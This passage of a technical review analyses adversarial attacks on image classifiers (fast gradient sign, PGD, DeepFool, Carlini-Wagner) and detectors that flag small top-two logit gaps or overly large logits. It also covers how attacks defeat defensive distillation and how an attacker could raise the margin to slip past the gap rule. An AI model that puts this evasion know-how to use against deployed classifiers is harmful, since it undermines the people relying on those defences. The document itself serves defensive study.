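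Rounding can undo an attack that ends with a margin of exactly zero, because a saved picture has to use whole steps of 1/255. It can move each value by up to 1/510, which in the four-pixel classifier could change d by as much as 0.02, slightly less than DeepFool's lead of 0.024. Carlini and Wagner adjusted pixels one at a time after rounding until the wrong label returned. Attackers commonly require a small fixed lead, which Zhang and colleagues describe in their 2019 work on zero-confidence attacks. This lead is the same number of logits for every picture, whereas the lead produced by DeepFool's multiplier varies with the clean margin.

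### Attacks that spend their whole budget

The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues consists of a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J)

Here J is the cross-entropy loss, which equals −log of the correct class's probability, and ε is the budget in the L-infinity norm. The method does not account for an image's distance from the boundary, so it moves an image close to the boundary far past it and may not move a more distant one far enough to reach it.

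PGD takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₖ₊₁ = clip( xₖ + α · sign(∇J(xₖ)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε, and clipping moves any value more than ε from the original back to the edge of the permitted range. An earlier version, the basic iterative method, starts from the original picture. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) explains that PGD is the same procedure with a random starting point within ε of the original.

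The four-pixel picture shows what happens at the boundary. With ε = 0.20, α = 0.05 and no random start, the steps are:

| Step | L-infinity size | Predicted class | Logit margin | Confidence | Loss J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A (correct) | 1.2 | 76.9% | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.05 | A | 0.7 | 66.8% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.10 | A | 0.2 | 55.0% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.15 | B (wrong) | 0.3 | 57.4% | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.20 | B | 0.8 | 69.0% | 1.17 |

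The label changes at the third step, but the attack continues because the loss J is still rising. A tie between two classes corresponds to a loss of 0.69, and J passes that value without a jump or pause. After the fourth step, the perturbation has reached its maximum allowed size, and the clip operation cancels any further movement.

Cross-entropy, J, rises faster after the boundary than before it. With two classes, J increases with the wrong class's lead at a rate equal to the wrong class's probability. In the table, that rate rises from 0.23 at the start to 0.69 at the end, and it approaches 1 as the lead grows. When the lead is large, J is nearly equal to it, so J has no ceiling at which an attack would stop.

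However, an attack can reach a high loss without making the model confident in any one wrong class. Cross-entropy measures only how improbable the correct class has become, and the lost probability can be split among several wrong classes. If two wrong classes each have a logit of 5 and the correct class has −5, the loss is very high, at 10.7, but the two wrong classes are tied and confidence is only 50%. An attacker who wants one wrong class to dominate can instead choose a target class in advance and minimise −log of its probability, which requires raising the target above every other class, including the other wrong ones.

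The first published results showed that such errors can be highly confident. On MNIST with a budget of 0.25, a quarter of the full brightness range, Goodfellow and colleagues made a shallow softmax classifier mislabel 99.9% of the test pictures with an average confidence of 79.3%. For a deeper maxout network, the average confidence was 97.6%. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.1, a convolutional maxout network mislabeled 87% of the pictures and gave the incorrect labels an average probability of 96.6%.

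These budgets were large by later standards. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.25 gives an L2 size of up to 7.0, whereas Carlini and Wagner's attack, aimed at random wrong classes on a different MNIST network, needed an average of 1.76. The confidence of the errors also depended on the type of network. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a radial basis function network, which gives a class a high score only when the picture is close to a stored template for that class. At the same budget of 0.25, it mislabelled 55.4% of the digits with an average confidence of 1.2%, compared with an average confidence of 60.6% on clean pictures. Confidence can fall this low because this type of network scores each class separately, without softmax. Its scores fall in every direction away from the templates, so pushing a picture further does not produce a confident error.

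Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the confident errors of ordinary networks to the networks' nearly linear behaviour, which they had also seen in the logits of the single digit described earlier. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this explanation. Ordinary networks divide the space of pictures into regions and are exactly linear within each, so if the explanation were right, a picture and its fast gradient sign version should lie in the same region. They lay in different regions, and the path between them was much less linear than a path in a random direction.

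That finding rules out exact linearity, but it is weaker evidence about how the margin grows, because a path can cross many regions while the margin's slope changes only slightly at each crossing. Carlini and Wagner tested this more directly on 1,000 pictures each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Along the straight line from the original picture to the altered one, the target class's logit was mostly linear, with a correlation above 0.9. That result still allows the kind of curvature that makes DeepFool overshoot.

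Using one budget for all pictures also gives many of them a far larger perturbation than they need. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method, they gave the sign method the smallest budget that fooled a network on 90% of the pictures. For GoogLeNet on ImageNet, that budget produced perturbations averaging 4.7% of the picture's L2 length, compared with 0.19% for DeepFool. Part of the difference comes from the norm, since the sign method changes every pixel by the same amount, which is inefficient in L2. The rest arises because the method's single step takes a less direct route to each picture's decision boundary and continues past it.

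An attacker can turn a fixed-budget method into a minimal-norm one by repeating it with different budgets and keeping the smallest that works. Carlini and Wagner did this to make their comparisons fair. On CIFAR-10, with the easiest wrong class as the target, the iterated gradient sign method then produced perturbations with an average L-infinity size of 0.0078, slightly below the 0.0092 of their own L-infinity attack. The resulting images lie near the decision boundary, even though the same method normally produces confident errors when run with a fixed budget. Predicting confidence therefore requires knowing which attack was used, whether the attacker searched over budgets and, for the Carlini-Wagner attack, the value of κ.

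### Measurements of size and confidence together

The ideal experiment would raise κ or the budget step by step on one set of pictures and one network, and record both the perturbation size and the confidence at each step. Carlini and Wagner recorded neither in the best-known sweep of κ. They raised κ from 0 to 40 on MNIST to measure how often pictures made for one network would also fool another, a property called transfer. With two ordinary networks, each trained on half of the data, the transfer rate rose steadily until κ reached 20 and then levelled off near 100%. Transfer gives attackers a reason to want large margins, but the result does not show how much larger the perturbations had to be.

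*A Comprehensive Review of Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning* (2024) states that a higher κ should produce images further from the original and more confident errors, but its own tests of the attack kept κ at 0.

Xu and colleagues published both perturbation size and confidence for several attacks on three networks, using the first 100 correctly labelled test pictures from each data set. The results below include their basic iterative method and their Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, which targeted the next class in the list.

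| Data set and network | Attack | Success rate | L-infinity size | L2 size | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7-layer network | Fast gradient sign | 46% | 0.302 | 5.905 | 93.9% |
| | Basic iterative | 91% | 0.302 | 4.758 | 99.6% |
| | Carlini-Wagner L2 | 99% | 0.656 | 2.866 | 99.2% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | Fast gradient sign | 85% | 0.016 | 0.863 | 84.9% |
| | Basic iterative | 92% | 0.008 | 0.368 | 95.3% |
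| | DeepFool | 98% | 0.028 | 0.235 | 73.5% |
| | Carlini-Wagner L2 | 100% | 0.034 | 0.288 | 97.9% |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | Fast gradient sign | 99% | 0.008 | 3.009 | 64.0% |
| | Basic iterative | 100% | 0.004 | 1.406 | 99.7% |
| | DeepFool | 89% | 0.027 | 0.726 | 79.6% |
| | Carlini-Wagner L2 | 90% | 0.019 | 0.666 | 76.3% |

Attacks with larger perturbations did not produce more confident errors. On ImageNet, the fast gradient sign method's perturbations were about twice as large as the basic iterative method's in either norm, but its errors had 64.0% confidence, compared with 99.7% for the iterative method. Both methods follow the gradient of the same loss, but the iterative one recalculates it at each step, so more of its movement raises the loss. The same reversal appears on CIFAR-10, though it is smaller.

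The two MNIST rows with an L-infinity size of 0.302 come closest to a controlled comparison, because only the direction of the perturbation differs. Average confidence was 93.9% for the single-step method and 99.6% for the iterative method. But the attacks fooled the network on different sets of pictures, with success rates of 46% and 91%, so the two averages may not cover the same pictures.

DeepFool's confidence figures of 73.5% and 79.6% are well above the 55% of the linear example. If the top two classes held all the probability, these would correspond to logit margins of about 1.0 and 1.4. One reason for the higher figures is that Xu and colleagues adjusted each attack's settings to produce confident errors, because a defender could easily reject unconfident ones. The results therefore show what DeepFool can produce when an attacker wants more confidence, but are little evidence of where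 it usually stops. The Carlini-Wagner figures likewise do not come from the κ = 0 version, which stops close to the boundary.

Normal confidence also varies between networks. On clean pictures, it averaged 99.4% for the MNIST network, 92.2% for DenseNet and 75.5% for MobileNet. The Carlini-Wagner errors on ImageNet, at 76.3%, were about as confident as MobileNet's predictions on clean pictures. DeepFool's errors on CIFAR-10 had similar confidence, but this was almost 19 points below DenseNet's average on clean pictures.

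The missing sweep can't be reliably replaced by combining results from Carlini and Wagner, who used κ = 0, with those from Xu and colleagues, who used high-confidence settings. On MNIST, the average L2 size is larger in the high-confidence experiment, as expected (2.87 versus 1.76). On CIFAR-10, it is smaller (0.288 versus 0.33). The CIFAR-10 experiments used different networks and target classes, and these differences evidently outweighed the effect of κ.

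### When the probability can rise no further

As described earlier, all of these confidence figures round to exactly 1 once the logit margin is large enough. Ozbulak and colleagues prove that after this point, known as softmax saturation, raising the top logit does not change the reported confidence. No genuine photograph in the ImageNet validation set gave "radio" a logit above about 23, but even the mildest of their three altered fox photographs gave it one more than four times as high.

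The hidden growth can affect whether an image also fools other networks. Ozbulak and colleagues altered ImageNet photographs to fool a network called VGG-16 and kept going long after the label had changed. At intervals, they checked how many of the pictures also fooled ResNet-50. Confidence on VGG-16 reached 100% almost immediately and stayed there, while the share that fooled ResNet-50 was still increasing.

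The experiment shows that equally confident errors can differ greatly in their ability to fool a network that the attacker did not use. It does not prove that higher logits caused the better transfer, because the attack raised the target logit directly without limiting perturbation size, so the images also moved further from the originals.

Low confidence can be just as misleading. In a second version, Ozbulak and colleagues raised the logits of two wrong classes together, adjusting the steps to keep them close. If the top two logits are 100 and 99.5 and the rest are below 50, confidence is only 62%, even though both leading logits are far above anything a genuine photograph produces. In the experiment, confidence stayed at about 60% while transfer improved. The top logit would have revealed the strength of these pictures, but the logit margin would not, because the attack kept it small.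 Ozbulak and colleagues suggest checking the raw logits as a first line of defence.

Saturation also hinders attacks that use probabilities. When a network is very sure of the correct label, the target's probability is so close to zero that small changes to the picture barely affect it. Carlini and Wagner found that the gradient of one probability-based objective averaged about one millionth near the original picture and about one half near the altered one. A value of the weight c large enough to start the search was therefore far too large by the end, so they used logits in their objective instead. On MNIST, with random wrong classes as targets, replacing a cross-entropy objective with one based on logits cut the average L2 size from 4.35 to 3.47.

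Defensive distillation took this effect to an extreme, and for a time it looked very successful. The defender trains a network on another network's probabilities, dividing all logits by a temperature such as 100 before softmax, and removes the division when the network is used. Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the absolute logits averaged 482 in such a network and 5.8 in an ordinary one. Most probabilities rounded to exactly 0 or 1 and the gradient rounded to zero, so attacks that relied on the gradient of the probabilities had no direction to follow. In the original tests on MNIST, an earlier attack's success rate had fallen from 91% at temperature 1 to 0.5% at temperature 100.

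The Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses logits, still succeeded on every picture. With random wrong classes as targets, the average L2 size of the perturbation rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. These increases are tiny compared with the growth in the logits, and on MNIST the average size showed almost no correlation with the temperature. The network had become far more confident about clean pictures, but its decision boundary was not much further from them.

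If all of a network's logits are multiplied by 100, a κ of 10 requires no more of the attacker than a κ of 0.1 did before. A clean margin of 10 becomes 1,000, and the 2% overshoot of a DeepFool attack on the logits puts the wrong class ahead by 20 instead of 0.2. An image just past the boundary would then have a reported confidence of exactly 1.

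## Flagging images whose top two classes are too close

### From a stopping point to a detector

An image that has barely crossed the decision boundary gets nearly equal scores for two classes, which is unusual for a clean picture. Hendrycks and Gimpel made an early form of this observation, about softmax outputs, in *Visible Progress on Adversarial Images and a New Saliency Map* (2016). They altered pictures step by step towards a randomly chosen wrong label, penalised the squared L2 size of the change, and stopped as soon as the network's confidence exceeded 50%. They mainly wanted to know whether a different colour format would make the perturbations visible. In a later version of the paper, they noted that attacks which stop near 50% produce softmax outputs unlike those of clean pictures, on which networks are usually much more confident.

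When the top class has a probability of 50%, the runner-up may be close or far behind. In a network with ten classes, a single other class could hold the remaining 50%, leaving no gap, or the other nine could share it equally at about 5.6% each, leaving a gap of about 44 percentage points. An attack that starts from a confident prediction mostly moves probability from the original class to the target, so the original class probably holds most of the remainder. A detector that measures the gap directly does not depend on this assumption.

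The argument for such a detector, the gap rule, has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A minimal-norm attack stops just past the decision boundary, where the top two scores are nearly equal.
2. Few clean pictures have nearly equal top two scores.
3. A small top-two gap is therefore evidence that a picture came from a minimal-norm attack.

The strength of this evidence is the share of attacked images below the threshold divided by the share of clean images below it. If 95% of attacked images and 5% of clean images fall below the threshold, a gap that small is 19 times as common among attacked images. Whether a flagged image is more likely to be attacked than clean also depends on how common attacks are. A large gap is evidence only against a minimal-norm attack, since a fixed-budget attack can leave the wrong class far ahead.

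Measured in pixel values, clean pictures often lie close to the decision boundary, contrary to the common premise that they lie far from it, and this is why small perturbations work. *The Odds are Odd* (2019) gives an average L2 distance to the nearest boundary of 0.27 for natural pictures and 0.37 for adversarial ones, measured with DeepFool and an extra search to locate the boundary precisely. The adversarial images evidently came from an attack that continued well past the boundary, because a minimal-norm attack would have left them at a distance near zero.

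For the gap rule to work, clean images only need a large gap between their top two scores, even if they are close to the boundary in L2 distance. In a roughly linear network, an image 0.27 from its boundary has a logit margin of about 10 if the margin changes by 37 per unit of L2 distance. If the margin changed by only 4 per unit, the same image would have a margin of about 1.1, and a defender would need a much lower threshold to avoid flagging it.

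### The test on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Classification Score Approach for Detecting Adversarial Example in Deep Neural Network*, proposed the gap rule as a complete detector. It uses an existing classifier and requires no retraining, no second network and no change to the picture. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the picture through the classifier and read off the score for every class.
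2. Subtract the second-highest score from the highest.
3. Flag the picture if the difference is smaller than a threshold T, and accept it otherwise.

The paper's example is a handwritten 8 that the network labels correctly, with a score of 14.1 for "8". After the attack, "7" scores 8.417 and "8" scores 8.411. The gap is 0.006, so the network's confidence in "7" can be at most 50.15%. The paper's description of the method also mentions the softmax layer, but these scores are too large to be probabilities, and the gaps it reports are on the scale of logits.

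For MNIST, Kwon and colleagues used a small convolutional network that labelled more than 99% of clean pictures correctly. For CIFAR-10 they used VGG19, a deeper network that labelled more than 91% correctly. They attacked both with the L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner method, running 500 iterations on MNIST and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. For each data set they made 1,000 untargeted images, where any wrong label would do, and 1,000 targeted images, each aimed at a randomly chosen wrong label. They compared these with 1,000 clean pictures. Every attack in the comparison fooled the classifier.

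| Pictures | Average logit gap | Confidence at that gap | Clean average ÷ attacked average | Reported detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean | 10.641 | 99.998% | – | – |
| MNIST, untargeted | 0.0119 | 50.3% | 894 | 99.05% |
| MNIST, targeted | 0.0068 | 50.2% | 1,565 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 1.623 | 83.5% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 0.131 | 53.3% | 12 | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 0.082 | 52.0% | 20 | 95.8% |

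The values in the confidence column come from applying the two-class formula to an image whose gap equals the average. The ratios are calculated from the averages. The paper's discussion gives much smaller ratios, such as 90 and 200 for MNIST, which do not match its own figures.

On MNIST, the gap between the top two classes averages more than 10 logits for clean digits and about 0.01 for attacked ones. The separation is much weaker on CIFAR-10, because the clean gaps are smaller and the attacked gaps are larger. The average gap there after an untargeted attack is 8% of the clean average. DeepFool's multiplier would leave only 2% of the clean gap in a linear two-class network, so the Carlini-Wagner images on CIFAR-10 ended further past the boundary, relative to the clean gap. That attack moves in finite steps, and on a nonlinear network the last successful step need not land exactly where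 the two classes tie.

Kwon and colleagues attribute the poorer result on CIFAR-10 to the classifier's lower accuracy, and expect detection to worsen in proportion as accuracy falls. Two data sets are too few to establish a proportion, especially since the networks, picture format and attack settings also differed. Some link is plausible, because pictures that a network mislabels without any attack tend to lie near its decision boundary, as Mickisch and colleagues found in small networks. VGG19 mislabelled up to 9% of the clean CIFAR-10 pictures. If a detector flags one of these, it is wrong to report an attack but right to warn that the label is unreliable.

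### Larger perturbations with smaller gaps

The targeted images needed larger perturbations than the untargeted ones on both data sets. This is expected, because an attacker who wants a particular label may have to move an image farther than the nearest class boundary. Yet the targeted images had smaller gaps between their top two classes, 0.0068 versus 0.0119 on MNIST and 0.082 versus 0.131 on CIFAR-10.

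Kwon and colleagues interpret the difference between targeted and untargeted images as a trend in which the gap shrinks as the perturbation grows. Their comparison of the two data sets contradicts this, because the CIFAR-10 images had both larger perturbations and larger gaps than the MNIST images.

Both gaps are small because of the stopping rule. When the Carlini-Wagner attack doesn't require the new class to lead by a set margin, it ends with the top two classes nearly tied, however large the perturbation. Any gap that remains is left by the search. On MNIST, these remaining gaps are so small that the difference between targeted and untargeted images corresponds to about 0.1 percentage points of confidence.

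This also limits how far the detection rates apply to other attackers. Kwon and colleagues describe their setting as a limited-knowledge attack, in which the attacker knows everything about the classifier but does not know the threshold T. The experiments also assume that the attacker makes no attempt to avoid a detector. An attacker who merely suspected that someone was checking the gap could set the Carlini-Wagner constant κ to 5 or 10 without knowing T. Kwon and colleagues accept that an attacker who knows the threshold can exceed it, and argue that the larger perturbation would be easier to notice by other means.

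### Errors on clean pictures

The reported detection rates probably include errors on clean images as well. The share of 1,000 attacked images that the detector flagged must be a multiple of 0.1%, so it cannot be 99.05%. However, 19 errors among 1,000 attacked and 1,000 clean images would give that rate. If all four rates combine the two groups in this way, they put an upper limit on the false positive rate, which is reached if every error was a false alarm.

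| Test | Combined error | False positive rate if errors split evenly | Highest possible false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 0.95% | 0.95% | 1.9% |
| MNIST, targeted | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 5.3% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 4.2% | 4.2% | 8.4% |

The even split is a reasonable guess, because Kwon and colleagues looked for a "sweet spot", a threshold T that kept errors on both groups acceptably low. Raising T catches more attacked images but also flags more clean ones. Kwon and colleagues suggest a value as low as 0.05 for a defender who wants few false alarms. On CIFAR-10, that is below the average top-two gap of attacked images for both kinds of attack, so at least some attacked images would go undetected.

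They chose the thresholds from the error curves for the same pictures on which they reported the rates, which makes the results look somewhat better than a defender should expect. This bias is probably small because they had only one number to adjust. A more practical difficulty is that the best threshold depended on the attack. In a further experiment on MNIST, they used 0.25 for untargeted images and 0.10 for targeted ones, but a defender does not know which kind of attack to expect and has to choose one value.

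The average gaps don't show how often clean pictures would be falsely flagged, though Kwon and colleagues cite them as a reason to think that clean pictures with two close scores are rare. Suppose 950 clean pictures have a gap of 1.70 and 50 have a gap of 0.10. The average is 1.62, almost exactly the CIFAR-10 figure, and a threshold of 0.25 would flag 5% of the clean pictures. If all 1,000 had a gap of 1.62, the average would be the same, but the threshold would flag none.

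The averages are more informative about missed attacks, because a gap cannot be negative. By Markov's inequality, the share of attacked images with gaps at or above the threshold T is at most the average gap divided by T. The average gap for untargeted MNIST images is 0.0119, so at most 4.8% of them can have gaps of 0.25 or more. For targeted MNIST images and a threshold of 0.10, the limit is 6.8%. For untargeted CIFAR-10 images and a threshold of 0.25, it is 52%, which is too loose to be useful.

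Results for softmax confidence, which is closely related to the gap, suggest that detection on CIFAR-10 is weakest for clean images with low scores. Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*, used confidence to separate DeepFool images from clean ones. DeepFool images had an average confidence of 54.0%, against 94.8% for correctly labelled images. The 54.0% average is close to the 55% that the linear calculation gives for a clean margin of 10, and far below the 73.5% that Xu and colleagues obtained by adjusting DeepFool to produce confident errors.

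The AUROC was 0.981 on MNIST and 0.950 on CIFAR-10, so on both datasets confidence correctly ranked the large majority of pairs of clean and attacked images. But with a threshold that accepted 95% of clean images, the detector missed none of the DeepFool images on MNIST and 50.8% of them on CIFAR-10. A modest number of clean CIFAR-10 images with very low confidence is enough to cause this, because accepting them requires lowering the threshold into the range where the attacked images lie.

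### Adding noise as a second check

Kwon and colleagues also combined the gap rule with a second check, in which they added a little random noise to each picture and compared the labels before and after. A clean digit in the middle of its class should keep its label, but the noise may push an attacked digit next to the boundary back across it. In their example, an attack had made a network classify a 7 as a 4, and the noise restored the correct label.

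The noise check alone detected about 65% of the attacked MNIST images. In a linear two-class network, noise would push an image on the boundary back to the right side about half the time, so 65% is only moderately better. Kwon and colleagues then applied the gap rule to the images that had passed the noise check. Together, the two checks detected 99.5% of untargeted images and 99.9% of targeted ones, compared with 99.05% and 99.9% for the gap rule alone.

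The improvement is small because the gap rule had left few errors to correct. A more confident attack also makes both checks less effective, because an image further past the boundary has a larger gap and added noise is less likely to change its label.

### Thresholds on logits and on probabilities

Kwon and colleagues used logits, but a defender could apply the same rule to probabilities. In a network with two classes, the probability gap, tanh(m/2), always rises with the logit margin m, so a threshold of 0.25 on the logit margin flags the same images as a threshold of tanh(0.125) = 0.124 on the probability gap.

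With more classes, the gap shrinks to (1 − R) tanh(m/2), where R is the probability of all classes below the top two, and the two scales can rank pictures differently. The choice of scale can then decide which pictures the detector flags, as in this ten-class network with one unclear clean picture and one attacked picture:

| Picture | Highest logit | Second-highest | Other eight | Logit gap | Probability gap |
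|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean but unclear | 1.5 | 0 | 0 each | 1.5 | 0.258 |
| Attacked | 6.0 | 5.2 | −5 each | 0.8 | 0.380 |

A threshold of 1 on the logit gap flags the attacked picture and accepts the clean one. A threshold of 0.3 on the probability gap does the opposite. The clean picture's probability gap is small because the other nine classes, each unlikely on its own, together have two thirds of the probability.

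Because 1 − R is never more than 1, the probability gap is never more than tanh(m/2). Every image with a logit gap below T therefore has a probability gap below tanh(T/2). Switching from a threshold of T on the logit gap to tanh(T/2) on the probability gap keeps every flagged image flagged, and may also flag images whose probability is spread over many classes.

The largest logit gap that the matching probability threshold can flag depends on the number of classes. With T = 0.25 and all the losing classes tied, it would flag pictures with logit gaps of up to 0.88 in a ten-class network and up to 4.9 in a network with ImageNet's thousand classes. If nearly all the attacked images already have logit gaps below 0.25, most of the additional pictures flagged will be clean. The defender could compensate with a lower probability threshold, so finding out which scale works better on a particular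 network requires measurement.

Softmax saturation, by contrast, hardly affects the gap rule, because the rule has to distinguish small margins. If the top two classes held all the probability, a small margin m would give a probability gap of about m/2. The average MNIST gaps of 0.0068 and 0.0119 would become 0.0034 and 0.0060, so softmax would preserve their ratio almost exactly.

Saturation matters for a detector that looks for the opposite sign of an attack, a top logit that is too large. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) describe such a detector in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*. For each class, they collected the logits of correctly classified training pictures and calculated the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. They flag a picture if its top logit exceeds the 75th percentile by more than k times that range. With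 k = 3, the rule wrongly flagged between 0% and 0.07% of genuine pictures on five networks, and with k = 5 it flagged none of them.

The high-logit rule detects attacks that continue long after the label has changed. It would be useless with probabilities, because they saturate. The gap rule detects attacks that stop at the decision boundary, where the top logit is not unusually high.

A logit threshold does not carry over from one network to another, so a defender needs to choose T for each network from that network's own scores. Ozbulak and colleagues found that the distribution of top logits on clean pictures differed between data sets, between classes, and between VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on the same ImageNet pictures. In the study by Kwon and colleagues, a threshold of 0.25 would be about 2% of the average clean gap on MNIST and 15% on CIFAR-10.

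Uelwer, Michels and De Candido (2021), in *Learning to Detect Adversarial Examples Based on Class Scores*, criticise Kwon and colleagues for setting the threshold by hand. When they let an algorithm choose it, the rule distinguished clean from Carlini-Wagner pictures with 89.9% to 93.7% accuracy on three CIFAR-10 networks, slightly below the original results. They also object that the rule uses only the difference between the top two scores.

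The gap rule ignores the overall level of the logits. Adding 10 to every logit changes neither the logit gap nor any probability, so it doesn't affect either version of the rule. But the level can carry information about an attack. In the MNIST network that Aigrain and Detyniecki studied, the highest logit averaged 16.5 on clean digits and 3.4 on DeepFool images. They suggest that an attacker can lower the scores of the other classes more easily than raise the score of the wrong one. The highest score of the attacked 8 in the study by Kwon and colleagues also fell, from 14.1 to 8.417. A clean digit that looks like both a 4 and a 9 might have two high logits close together, while a DeepFool image might have two low ones, and the gap rule would treat both images alike.

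## Testing the rule on other attacks and on mixtures

Kwon and colleagues tested the gap rule on one attack, which stopped when the top two classes were nearly tied. A defender cannot choose the attack, so the rule also has to work on attacks that stop at other points and on mixtures of attacks. Uelwer and colleagues tested both cases on three CIFAR-10 networks, VGG19, GoogLeNet and ResNet18, which labelled about 93% to 94% of clean images correctly.

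### Four attacks on three networks

Three of the four attacks were the Carlini-Wagner attack, the fast gradient sign method and the basic iterative method. The fourth, the boundary attack, uses only the network's final label, not its class scores. It starts from an image that the network already mislabels and moves it towards the original in 25,000 small steps while keeping the wrong label, so it ends close to the decision boundary.

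| Attack | L2 size, VGG19 | L2 size, GoogLeNet | L2 size, ResNet18 | Altered pictures still labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 17.62 | 0.258 | 2.718 | 40% |
| Basic iterative | 8.99 | 0.048 | 0.230 | 4–5% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.246 | 0.014 | 0.056 | 0.3–5% |
| Boundary | 0.052 | 0.021 | 0.085 | 1–26% |

The sizes are averages and differ greatly between networks. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L2 size of 17.62 is equivalent to shifting every value by about 0.32, which anyone would notice. The last column matters more for detection. Uelwer and colleagues tuned the fast gradient sign method to succeed about half the time and the basic iterative method about 95% of the time.

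They compared the gap rule with a support vector machine, a standard method for learning a boundary between two groups of points. They trained it on all ten class scores from clean pictures and attacked versions of them. They set the gap rule's threshold by fitting a decision stump (a decision tree with a single split) to examples. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the three networks. Half of the pictures in each test were clean, so guessing would give 50%.

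| Attack | Gap rule | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 96.5–97.5% | 95.5–96.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 89.9–93.7% | 90.1–93.8% |
| Basic iterative | 81.5–85.5% | 83.6–98.7% |
| Fast gradient sign | 70.4–72.6% | 72.6–82.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner and basic iterative | 67.4–70.9% | 84.1–89.9% |
| Boundary and basic iterative | 72.7–73.6% | 84.9–95.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner and fast gradient sign | 78.7–80.8% | 79.3–83.7% |
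| Boundary and fast gradient sign | 77.9–82.5% | 78.9–85.8% |

The gap rule worked best on the two attacks that stop near the decision boundary, and it slightly outperformed the trained detector on the boundary attack. Using all ten class scores adds little when the gap between the top two already separates adversarial images from clean ones.

The low figures for the fast gradient sign method are harder to interpret, because the detectors had to recognise altered pictures whether or not the attack had worked. The network mislabels about 60% of the altered pictures. A detector that flagged only those would catch every harmful picture and raise no false alarms, but its accuracy would be just (60% + 100%)/2 = 80%, so the gap rule's 70% to 73% is less poor than it looks. On VGG19 the support vector machine reached 82%, so it must have recognised some altered pictures that had kept their correct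 labels.

The gap rule scores 82% to 85% on the basic iterative method, which looks surprisingly good for an attack that usually produces high-confidence predictions. The decision stump probably explains this, because it learns which side of the threshold to flag as well as where to put the threshold. If attacked images have larger gaps than clean ones, the stump can flag large gaps, but that would no longer be the rule Kwon and colleagues proposed.

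### Two attacks and one threshold

In the mixed tests, half of the images were clean and a quarter came from each of two attacks. The gap rule's accuracy was at least 81% on Carlini-Wagner or basic iterative images alone, but it fell to between 67% and 71% when the two were mixed, probably because one attack leaves gaps that are too small and the other leaves gaps that are too large. This explanation is an inference, since Uelwer and colleagues did not publish the gaps.

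A single threshold can miss one attack entirely when a dataset mixes two. Suppose, for example, that every Carlini-Wagner image has a logit gap of 0.1, every clean image has a gap between 2 and 10, and every basic iterative image has a gap of 15. Flagging gaps below 1 catches the first attack and misses the second, while flagging gaps above 12 does the reverse. Either choice gives an accuracy of 75%, and no single threshold does better. A support vector machine with a curved boundary can flag both extremes.

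The other mixtures support this explanation. If two attacks leave gaps on the same side of the clean ones, a threshold that works for one should work fairly well for the other, and mixing them should lower the score only slightly. On VGG19, the gap rule scored 89.9% on Carlini-Wagner images, 71.6% on fast gradient sign images and 80.8% on the two together, which is the average of the separate scores. On Carlini-Wagner and basic iterative images together, it scored 67.4%, well below the 87.6% average of its separate scores.

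The published F1 scores point the same way. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of flagged images that are really attacked. With equally many clean and attacked images, a detection rate t and a false positive rate f give

accuracy = (t + 1 − f) / 2 and F1 = 2t / (t + f + 1)

so the two published figures determine t and f, assuming that F1 treats attacked images as the class to find. For the boundary attack alone on VGG19, the gap rule's accuracy of 97.5% and F1 of 97.4% imply that it flagged about 95% of attacked images and almost no clean ones. After mixing with the basic iterative method, the figures are 73.5% and 63.7%, which imply a detection rate of about 47%, again with almost no false alarms. That is half of the earlier rate, as one would expect if the rule still caught the boundary images and missed nearly all the others.

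An average over a mixture still gives a detector credit for the half it catches. In *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection*, Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2023) use a stricter standard from earlier work. They attack each picture with several algorithms and several measures of error, discard the versions that fail to fool the classifier, and count a success only if the detector flags every remaining version. A rule that caught every Carlini-Wagner image and no basic iterative image would detect 50% of an even mixture, but under the stricter standard it would score zero on pictures for which both attacks worked.

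To remedy this, they combine several detectors that use the logits, each suited to a different attack. For each image, the combined detector gives the probability of an attack that minimises its largest disagreement with any one detector. They measure disagreement with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which penalises contradicting a confident answer more than an uncertain one. If two detectors put the probability of an attack at 0.90 and 0.10, the combined answer is 0.50. For probabilities of 0.99 and 0.10, it is about 0.575, slightly above the plain average of 0.545. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), the combination outperformed the individual detectors against simultaneous attacks.

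### When attacked images are more confident than clean ones

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, directly measured how well confidence detects attacks as the perturbation budget grows. They tested 14 publicly released CIFAR-10 networks from five architecture families, using three random seeds for each network, for a total of 42 runs. In each run, they attacked 500 test images with ten steps of PGD at L-infinity budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The table gives the average AUROC for separating clean from attacked images.

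| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Label stability under six alterations | 0.761 | 0.774 | 0.709 |
| Consistency score, six alterations | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Consistency score, noise only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
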